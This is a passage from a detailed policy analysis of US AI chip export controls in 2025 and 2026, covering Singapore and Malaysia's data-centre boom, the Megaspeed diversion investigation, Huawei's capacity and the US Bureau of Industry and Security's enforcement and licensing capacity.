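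The third operator has a harder choice. Its tenant's 2,000 H100s total nearly 32 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold. It could cut the contract to about 750 chips, which would avoid the remote-access control but not the Malaysian licence requirement. It would still have to answer truthfully if BIS asked about its customers, and an official reviewing the Malaysian licence could still object to the smaller contract. Dropping the tenant might be safest if the operator cares more about getting its 20,000 chips than about renting out a tenth of them.

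### Objections before the comment deadline

The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The deadline for existing services to comply is four weeks later, so operators are unlikely to have an answer to their comments by then.

Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese companies from the rest. That would make the total easier to calculate but would be expensive for a cloud company, which saves money by moving customers' work to whichever machines are free.

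Gayed, who was recommending Nvidia's shares to investors, takes a much more favourable view. He calls the rule one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy and welcomes its preference for American companies. His claim about deregulation is fair for Poland and for American cloud companies, which are permanently free of the quotas, but not for a Malaysian operator, which needed no licence on 18 November and needed one the next day.

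## What the controls do to Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore and Malaysia were both in the AI Diffusion Rule's middle tier, and suppliers now generally need US licences to send advanced chips to either country. Companies mainly use Singapore to buy and trade chips that will run elsewhere, while Malaysia has become a place where they run the chips, often for Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule therefore threatens a much larger part of Malaysia's business than of Singapore's.

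### Why a trade hub fits badly into a tier

Suppose a Singapore company orders servers from an American supplier, ships them through Singapore's port to Johor, Malaysia, and rents them to an AI developer in Hangzhou, China. The AI Diffusion Rule's test of location and headquarters did not apply to the developer, which was covered only by the conditions attached to license exceptions and validated end-user status.

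A tier also applies the same rules to every business in a country. A Singapore hospital that installs servers in its own building poses little risk of diversion. A trading company that stores servers for a week and then reexports them poses more risk, because the chips change hands without being used in Singapore. Rules strict enough to control the trading company also burden the hospital. If the rules are lenient, a shell company can order as freely as the hospital can.

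Hubs would also have made the quotas harder to count. If a Singapore distributor had imported chips under one licence and later sent them to Malaysia under another, the same chips could have counted against both countries' allocations.

### Where Nvidia bills its sales and where the chips go

Nvidia's reported sales to Singapore made up 22 per cent of its global chip revenue, but companies there used only 1 per cent of the chips, according to 2025 figures cited in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country.

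The gap doesn't show whether chips were smuggled, because an invoice address doesn't record where a chip ended up. A chip billed in Singapore may go lawfully to a data centre in Japan. To trace the chips, investigators need shipping records from each country on the route, and Singapore's police have struggled to get them.

The new licence requirement depends on where chips are going, so a shipment from Taiwan to Japan does not need a licence merely because a Singapore office paid for it. The requirement therefore probably does not cover most of the sales behind the 22 per cent figure. Lawrence Wong expected some effect on transshipment but thought Singapore could manage it. He was more concerned about the chips that Singapore's own companies and data centres use.

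### Data centres in Singapore and Johor

Singapore has little spare land or electricity, and it paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022. In 2024, its government put the country's data centre capacity at more than 1.4 gigawatts and planned to add at least 300 megawatts. Many developers built in Johor instead, where land was cheaper and Singapore's networks were close by.

Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment in 2021 and RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The 2026 figure was 44 per cent of all the investment the government approved in those six months. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) put the total since 2021 at RM385.7 billion, or about $92 billion. These figures are approvals, so companies may spend the money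 over many years or not at all.

Approvals had already slowed before the November 2026 rule. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reported RM123.5 billion in approvals for the first nine months of the year. That leaves less than RM28 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of almost RM48 billion a quarter in the first half. A weak fourth quarter would therefore not prove that the rule had driven investors away.

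*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia had 55 data centres operating in November, out of 117 approved projects. Teoh put current capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The trade minister, Johari Ghani, said the 117 projects had a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, almost 17 times current capacity. Much of what was approved may never be built. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may have signed up for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, reserving half of it for Chinese clients. The penalty for unused power could be less than they stood to earn if the demand arrived.

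Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, calculated that 84 per cent of Southeast Asia's data centres are colocation sites, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling and tenants bring their own computers. Companies built the other 16 per cent for their own use. The landlords include American private equity firms, regional conglomerates and companies linked to China. The two largest China-linked operators, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35 per cent of the combined capacity of the ten biggest operators. Their main tie to China is ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

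The share of data-centre capacity serving Chinese customers is uncertain, partly because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's current capacity served the Chinese market. Garcia Herrero estimated that more than 45 per cent of capacity in Malaysia and Thailand was linked to China through its owners or tenants. Across Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia, she put the figure at 32 per cent based on known owners and tenants, and at 63 per cent if every unknown tenant was Chinese. Some of these customers run social media and shopping services that may need few advanced chips, so their share of AI computing could differ from their share of capacity.

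### Which projects would have fitted under the old quotas

The Malaysian government reports project sizes in megawatts, while BIS set its quotas in TPP. TrendForce's estimate for the Abu Dhabi campus implies that each Nvidia GB300 chip needs about 2 kilowatts. At that rate, a country allocation of 790 million TPP spent entirely on GB300s would have used only 26 megawatts, less than 2 per cent of Malaysia's current capacity. Spent on older H100s, which need roughly 1.5 kilowatts each, it would have used about 75 megawatts.

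The table shows what would have fitted if one company had owned all the chips in a project and used only GB300s. The average approved project in Malaysia has a maximum demand of about 200 megawatts.

| Power used for AI chips | GB300s | TPP | Within the country allocation? | Within the national VEU cap for 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 10,000 | 600 million | Yes, if other buyers had used less than a quarter of it | Yes |
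| 100 MW | 50,000 | 3 billion | No | Yes |
| 200 MW | 100,000 | 6 billion | No | No, about a fifth too large |

Many real projects would have fitted under the cap more easily because they also hold ordinary servers. The cap also applied to the owner of the chips, so three validated tenants could have shared a 200-megawatt building without any of them reaching the cap. The schedule would still have slowed the largest projects, since a national validated firm could have run only about 53 megawatts of GB300s at the end of 2025.

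An American company with universal status could have filled the 200-megawatt building only if it owned the equivalent of about 1.4 million GB300s worldwide. In Singapore, buyers without validated status could have used less than a tenth of the planned 300 megawatts for GB300s.

### Which projects need a licence now

Advanced chips for projects of any size in Malaysia now need a licence, unless they are for American companies or covered by an older exception. The requirement matters most for the 62 approved projects that have not opened, since they still have to get any advanced chips they need.

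In a colocation building, the company receiving the chips matters more than the landlord, so Malaysian landlords have a strong reason to seek American tenants.

Having Chinese customers can also bring a project under the remote-access control. Chips drawing only 0.4 megawatts reach its threshold, and a 5-megawatt hall of GB300s rented to a Chinese developer would exceed it twelve times over. The deadline for existing services is February 2027, so a large part of the Chinese business in Johor could depend on decisions BIS makes this winter.

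### What investigators have alleged, charged and found

Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies over the server trade, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The offences include fraud by false representation in buying servers, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Under Singapore law, prosecutors have to prove that the accused lied, but not that anyone broke US export controls. A conviction would not by itself show that chips reached China, and the ministry's statement does not mention any convictions.

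The largest case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and former Nvidia customer. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after identifying possible diversion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. These are allegations, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

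Singapore's police began their own investigation in February 2025 into companies that had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia. They wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else. The police did not learn that the US was interested in Megaspeed until 24 June, when BIS inspected the company in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs said that the American server maker Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI produced little help.

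In February 2026, the police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

Part of the Malaysian case may concern rental instead of smuggling. Tan relayed a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the conglomerate YTL. If the chips belonged to Megaspeed and stayed in Johor, Alibaba's use could have been the kind of remote access that US rules largely left unrestricted until November 2026. But the 2023 headquarters rule would have required a licence if Alibaba had secretly owned the chips or Megaspeed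 had a Chinese parent.

On 23 November 2026, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List. They were Megaspeed, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata in Singapore; Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International, listed under Malaysia; and Megaspeed (Thailand). Malaysia's trade ministry says PT Megaspeed is not a Malaysian company, and Tan identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

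BIS listed the companies because of the "significant risk" that they were "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to a filing quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It can list a company on this basis without proving that the company diverted a chip. The timing may also reflect political pressure. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that Megaspeed was not yet on the list. The case had become a scandal that month because of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and the former head of Megaspeed.

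### Estimates of smuggling and rental

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates rely on known cases, market evidence and assumptions about what investigators have missed. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This range is too wide to establish much beyond the fact that smuggling was substantial. It also covers all routes, so it doesn't show how many chips went through Singapore or Malaysia.

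Rental is somewhat easier to estimate because data centres are large and some of their tenants are known. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China rents 23 per cent of its computing power abroad in 2026 and could rent 32 per cent in 2027. She says Southeast Asia meets about two-thirds of this overseas demand. If both figures are right, the region supplies roughly 15 per cent of China's computing power. Much of this rental was lawful, so the figure doesn't measure diversion, but it may explain why the US government chose to regulate rental.

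### The two governments' own controls

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its Ministry of Home Affairs says it expects companies to take them into account and does not condone using fraud to evade them. In practice, Singapore prosecutes false statements and lets American officials carry out their own checks. The BIS inspection of Megaspeed was voluntary, so this approach works best with companies that are willing to be inspected.

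Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to take US AI chips out of the country, so its customs officers can enforce a Malaysian rule against someone who reexports a server without permission. But Malaysia does not require a licence to import the chips, which makes it harder for officials to know how many should still be in the country. The permit rule also does not cover chips that stay in Johor and serve Chinese customers.

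Nvidia's own terms went further on that point. Teoh reported that the company requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. But Nvidia earns more when its partners buy more chips, so it has less reason than a government to look closely at who is renting them.

### How the governments responded

Singapore responded to the November 2026 rule by offering to help with checks while asking for reliable access to chips. On 17 November, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Under Secretary Kessler, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. Singapore was also consulting companies about the effects, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026). A week later, Lawrence Wong said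 the two governments were developing "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026). Lawrence Wong also complained that the US had not given Singapore all the information it had requested.

Such a mechanism could suit both sides, since American officials would get access to data centres and Singapore would not have to enforce foreign law. It would be less useful for chips that have already left Singapore. As Lawrence Wong acknowledged, the country does not have full information about where they end up.

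Malaysia's position changed quickly in November. On the 10th, Johari Ghani said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether anyone had reexported chips. After the US announced the rule, Johari told data centres to comply but sought clarification on licensing and services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

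After BIS expanded the Entity List, Malaysia told data centres not to host, rent space to or serve any of the seven companies. This goes further than a listing, which mainly restricts what suppliers can send to the companies. Malaysia may have wanted to show that it could act without waiting for American pressure, or to protect data centres from being caught up in the case.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that he would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but not a similar condition for companies from China or elsewhere. The November 2026 rule mainly covers chips going into data centres, so Anwar may have been describing a separate negotiation about chip factories. Either way,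 Malaysia cannot veto the licence requirement, which the United States imposes on suppliers.

### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

BIS gave the same reason, the risk of diversion, for all five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) pointed out that the rule does not give the evidence for each country. Any explanation of why BIS chose a particular country is therefore partly guesswork.

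Thailand resembles Malaysia in its high share of China-linked capacity, and one of the seven listed companies is there. Indonesia has another Megaspeed subsidiary, if Malaysia's trade ministry and Tan are right about PT Megaspeed. Neither point shows that either government tolerated diversion. Brazil is the hardest to explain, because none of the seven companies is listed there and it is far from the route through Singapore and Johor. BIS may have unpublished evidence, but Brazilian officials could not learn from the rule what to fix to get their country off the list.

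### Who gains and who loses

The rule had been in force for only about two weeks at the start of December, so it was too early to measure its effect on construction, rents or Chinese AI development. The early signs are hard to separate from the effects of the Megaspeed scandal. YTL Power, which owns YTL's data-centre business, lost an eighth of its market value in the week before the rule was announced. Bankers told Teoh that by then about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. On 17 November, the first day after the announcement, shares in MN Holdings fell as much as 19 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

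Garcia Herrero suggests watching chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases and licence approvals for Chinese tenants. Those should give a better idea of the effects in 2027 than a few days of share prices.

American cloud companies have the clearest advantage, since they are exempt from the Malaysian licence requirement and may be able to take over space that Chinese tenants leave. But President Trump said on 20 November that "we're not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and threatened companies with "tremendous penalties". He gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials. If he follows through, American companies could lose the advantage the rule has just given them.

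Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm cited by Xinhua, estimated that only about 36 per cent of the overseas capacity of large American cloud companies could move back to the United States. Some services need to be near their users, some countries restrict where data can go, and American data centres are short of power. The firm calculated that this could affect about 10 per cent of Malaysia's planned capacity, which implies that American companies account for a little over a quarter of it.

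The rule affects local operators differently. A data-centre landlord with American tenants may do well, and one that hosts ordinary business software may hardly be affected. Malaysian companies that buy chips to rent out are more exposed, especially if they depend on Chinese AI developers. Their lenders could suffer too. According to Garcia Herrero, Southeast Asian banks made 31 per cent of the $48 billion in syndicated loans that the region's data centres have raised since 2023. However, she could identify only $3.6 billion in loans by Chinese and Southeast Asian banks to projects that depend heavily on China.

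Chinese AI developers could lose an important source of computing power, and they cannot replace it by renting in another foreign country, because the same threshold applies there. Garcia Herrero mentions deals in Japan that are already under review. The developers can turn to Chinese chips, but she puts the performance of two leading models 55 to 75 per cent below the H100's. Developers may also win some licences, and shopping or video companies can use the exemption for recommender systems.

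Singapore's government probably has less to lose than Malaysia's, because most of the chips its companies buy never enter the country. It worries more about its reputation as a place to do business. Malaysia has staked much more on data centres, and it attracted investors partly by being open to both the United States and China. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) described this professed neutrality as part of the region's appeal. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion in approved investment across all industries, but China's RM38 billion is too much for Anwar to give up lightly. If Malaysian landlords replace their Chinese tenants with American ones, they will keep their buildings full but depend more on companies that President Trump wants to see build in the United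 States.

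## Whether limits on middle-tier countries serve their purpose

The AI Diffusion Rule was based on the assumption that middle-tier buyers had no good substitute for American chips, so the United States could decide how many they got and ask for security measures in return. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports that assumption for large orders. There is less reason to think BIS could have enforced the limits.

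### The case for limits

Supporters of the rule based their case on the large amount of computing power that developers need to train advanced AI models and run them for many users. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* described control of this computing power as the most promising way to steer AI towards America and its partners. Every major AI company depends on it, and a government can track chips more easily than software or ideas.

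Supporters also expected the largest clusters to move abroad if nothing stopped them. CSIS argued that data centres naturally go where power is cheap, building is easy and governments offer incentives. Those countries may not share American priorities, and the United States may find it hard to keep Chinese influence out of them. The 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi suggests that these conditions do attract large clusters. At TrendForce's ratio of power to chips, it could run about 2.5 million GB300s.

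Limits also let the United States offer access to more chips in exchange for tighter security. A Malaysian company that wanted 100,000 chips, for example, would have had to guard them to American standards. The White House presented the rule as a way to both thwart smuggling and raise security standards. Anthropic, the American AI developer, told BIS that the framework would let the United States set the standards for AI's future. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it competes with Chinese developers and the rule set no quota on chips in American data centres.

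The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) endorsed the rule's security aims but had doubts about carrying them out. It urged the government to match any revised rule to its enforcement capacity and warned that even a short pause in controls could "open the floodgates" for stockpiling and smuggling.

Some parts of the rule served these aims better than others. To catch smugglers, BIS has to know who is buying, and a licence requirement gives it that information. A country cap only limits the total that buyers in a country can purchase, whether they are smugglers or legitimate users such as hospitals. Validated end-user status required the guards and audits. A government could therefore drop the country caps and keep the licences and security conditions, as the United States has roughly done in the Gulf. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, told Bloomberg that replacing the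 caps with confidential case-by-case conditions had "threaded the needle", according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

### The case against

Opponents thought the limits would reduce American companies' sales and damage goodwill toward the United States. In January 2025, Nvidia described the rule as a threat to innovation and economic growth worldwide. Oracle predicted that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 per cent and hand that business to Chinese companies. Both companies stood to lose business, but that does not make their argument wrong. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned that countries told to choose between the United States and China might prefer China because it was not threatening to cut them off.

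The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* explains why lost sales might be hard to win back. When Britain banned Huawei's 5G equipment in 2020, replacing it cost $650 million and was expected to take seven years. A company that builds its first AI data centre around Huawei chips may likewise keep buying them after American chips become available.

The comparison with telecoms is imperfect, because data centres replace AI chips every few years. Switching costs also protect Nvidia where customers already use its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects even Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. The argument about lasting advantage is therefore strongest for buyers that don't already have Nvidia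 systems.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued instead that American developers need users worldwide because they learn from how people use their models. This is a better argument against limits on models than against limits on chips. An American company could still have served customers in Malaysia from a data centre in Japan, and validated data centres in Malaysia could have run finished models for anyone allowed to use them. The objection is stronger for countries that require companies to store data domestically.

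### What Huawei could supply

Huawei is China's leading AI chipmaker, and its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the country's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, up from 19,000 in June 2025. In a separate comparison that November, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

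| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 |
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| Horinger, projected for early 2028 | 141,000 |
| Cap for one national validated firm, 2027 | about 320,000 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | about 1,200,000 |

One site like Horinger would more than replace a country's allocation, but four such sites would be needed to match the 2027 cap of a single validated firm. Each would also be expensive to run, because Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1.5 for the H100 itself, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

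Huawei would struggle to build many such sites abroad because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. On those figures, Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would reach only about 11 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that China's shortage will get worse because its own demand is growing so fast.

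Huawei appears to have exported few AI chips, though public figures are scarce. In June 2025, Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips by 2026, but the minister's office withdrew the statement within a day or so. BIS's warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips gave buyers another reason to hesitate.

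Chinese state money could make Huawei's offer cheaper, and the Foundation for American Innovation points to the large state-bank loans behind China's green technology exports. But such financing would only help Huawei sell chips it is able to make.

Strict quotas for Malaysia would make little sense if the United States sold China three million H200s in a year. That is about 60 country allocations. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that such a sale would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028, and warned that China could then build data centres around the world that compete with American ones. The sale is hypothetical, and BIS has capped the volume of such exports.

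The threat of Chinese competition is a better argument against the country caps than against the validated end-user rules. Huawei could plausibly have supplied 6,000 chips to a bank whose country had used up its allocation, but it could not have supplied hundreds of thousands to each of several validated firms, so those firms had a strong reason to accept American terms.

### Which buyers would have reached the limits

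When BIS wrote the rule, the middle tier had only a small part of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found about 75 per cent of the capacity in its data in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The other 10 per cent included top-tier countries such as Japan and Germany. The data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so these shares are rough. Still, they make Oracle's forecast of an 80 per cent loss hard to believe. Unless the middle tier was about to grow enormously, American firms could have lost every sale there without losing anything close to that much of their market.

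Most middle-tier countries would probably never have reached their allocation of 50,000 H100s. About 150 allocations of that size come to 7.5 million H100s, but few of these countries had the power stations or customers to use their share. In the Gulf and Malaysia, however, the cap would have mattered almost immediately. G42's and Humain's approvals each exceeded one country's allocation, and a single large data centre in Malaysia could have used up that country's allocation.

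This pattern partly supports the rule's design, since the caps would have constrained the countries where large clusters were most likely to appear without affecting most others. For the same reason, the caps would have done little to stop smuggling through a country with few data centres, where a shell company could order thousands of chips and the total would stay well below the cap.

The limits on validated firms were looser, but they would have constrained the most ambitious projects, which supporters would count as a success. A national firm's cap for 2027 came to about 84,000 GB300s, which need about 170 megawatts. The UAE would have needed about 30 national firms at their caps to fill the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, or American companies large enough to place many chips there under their own limits.

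BIS also underestimated how fast the largest sites would grow. Its schedule implied that a leading cluster would grow about 2.7-fold in a year. At the end of 2026, a national firm's cap would have been 270,000 H100s, less than a quarter of Colossus 2. At the growth rate BIS assumed, that would put the firm about 18 months behind, instead of the intended 12. The comparison is approximate because Colossus 2 is a whole site and may not work as a single training cluster. But a cap fixed three years ahead would probably have become stricter than BIS intended.

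### BIS's staff and reach

If the rule had taken effect in May 2025, BIS would have had very few people abroad to check compliance. BIS had 12 export control officers overseas that June, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). They look into every kind of controlled product, including aircraft parts and machine tools. At one point a single officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*.

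BIS has grown since then and has asked for much more. The agency's total budget in the table comes from Torres Trade Law. The other figures come from *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler's testimony to a House committee (2026).

| | 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit's budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
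| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The right-hand column is a request to Congress, so Kessler had a reason to stress the shortage. But he was also admitting a weakness in his own agency when he said that its enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle".

BIS can punish large companies despite its small staff. Kessler said that its penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that its agents had helped to indict three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through South-East Asia. Large fines should make American suppliers more careful, but they are much less of a threat to a shell company in a third country, which may have no assets by the time BIS finds it.

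BIS had also slowed its additions to the Entity List, although listing a company requires less travel than inspecting one. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren wrote that BIS had added 465 entries in 2023 but none between October 2025 and late July 2026. BIS added the seven Megaspeed companies that November. Warren, a critic of the administration, attributed the slowdown to its leadership. She cited reports that officials had refused to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, which would reflect a policy choice rather than a lack of staff.

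BIS officials could have run a country cap mainly from Washington, by reviewing licences and adding up the chips on them, but they would not have learned from this where the chips were a year later. Under validated status, firms had to count their own chips and pay for outside audits, so BIS could have overseen 100,000 chips through one company's reports. It would still have needed people to check some of those reports in person. An officer visiting each of Malaysia's 55 operating data centres once a year would have to make more than one visit a week, and might have several other countries to cover.

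### Licence delays

Slow licensing can limit sales even if BIS intends to approve them. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 days in 2023, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), which cites the agency's reports to Congress. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than its average for 2019 to 2023, according to Warren's letter.

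Industry surveys report longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 per cent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, over twice the regulatory limit. The survey had only 31 substantive responses, and companies with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. It also combined sales to allies with sales to adversaries, and officials have good reason to spend longer reviewing sales to adversaries. BIS's average could understate waits if it counts only finished cases, because it would leave out long-delayed applications that are still awaiting a decision.

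The best figure on licence delays for allies comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to send chips to countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to Transport Topics. A person familiar with BIS replied that such sales need a licence only if the item could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist, so these may have been unusually difficult cases.

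BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19 per cent of its staff, since 2024, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licences. GAO, Congress's auditor, had told BIS in June 2025 to plan its workforce better. But staffing only partly explains the licensing delays. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and officials had suspended all licensing for a time in early 2025. The person familiar with BIS denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent fall in applications. New inspectors would not fix delays caused by senior officials holding on to files.

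BIS expected about 800 submissions from the AI Diffusion Rule, less than 3 per cent of the number it processed in 2025. Even several times as many would have been manageable. The work required for each one is a greater concern, because reviewing a licence for 15,000 H100s in Malaysia takes more expertise than reviewing a routine order for laboratory equipment, and BIS had lost many of the staff who had that expertise.

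Delay would have hurt unvalidated buyers most, because they would have faced it with each large purchase, and two or three months is a long time to hold a place in a queue for chips. A validated firm would have waited only once, but that wait could have been much longer than 62 days because it involved four departments and probably two governments.

The November 2026 rule requires BIS officials to process licences for five more countries and also find out who rents chips in data centres around the world. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless it requires something like customer identity checks. Bureaucracy Times adds that BIS has not shown how much of the diversion problem new licences would solve, and how much it could have solved by enforcing the existing rules better.

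Requiring licences for exports to only some countries also has a drawback that the old rule avoided. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that country-by-country controls could push smuggling into neighbouring countries and so revive the case for tiers. A smuggler who can no longer order freely in Malaysia can set up a company in a country with no licence requirement, and may have moved on by the time BIS adds that country to the list. This is a good argument for requiring licences everywhere, but it does not show that every country needed a cap.

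### Predictions that nobody could test

BIS never enforced the rule, so neither side's forecasts of lost sales, chips kept from China or clusters built in America have been tested. Malaysia's boom in 2025 and 2026 shows what happened without quotas, but not how many of its projects would have gone ahead under them. CNAS's warning about a pause in controls is just as hard to check. Megaspeed, the best-known case of suspected diversion, was already under investigation before BIS issued the rule.

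The Gulf comes closest to a test of whether restricted buyers turn to China. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had the money to buy elsewhere, but they waited about two years for large approvals and accepted security conditions to get American chips. Their choice is good evidence that the United States can get security commitments in exchange for chips, at least from rich governments that want the best hardware. It supports validated status more than country caps, because the Gulf governments were bargaining over large, supervised purchases by named companies. It is weaker evidence about a medium-sized company in Brazil or Indonesia, which has no sovereign wealth fund to bargain with and needs few enough chips that Huawei might be able to supply them.
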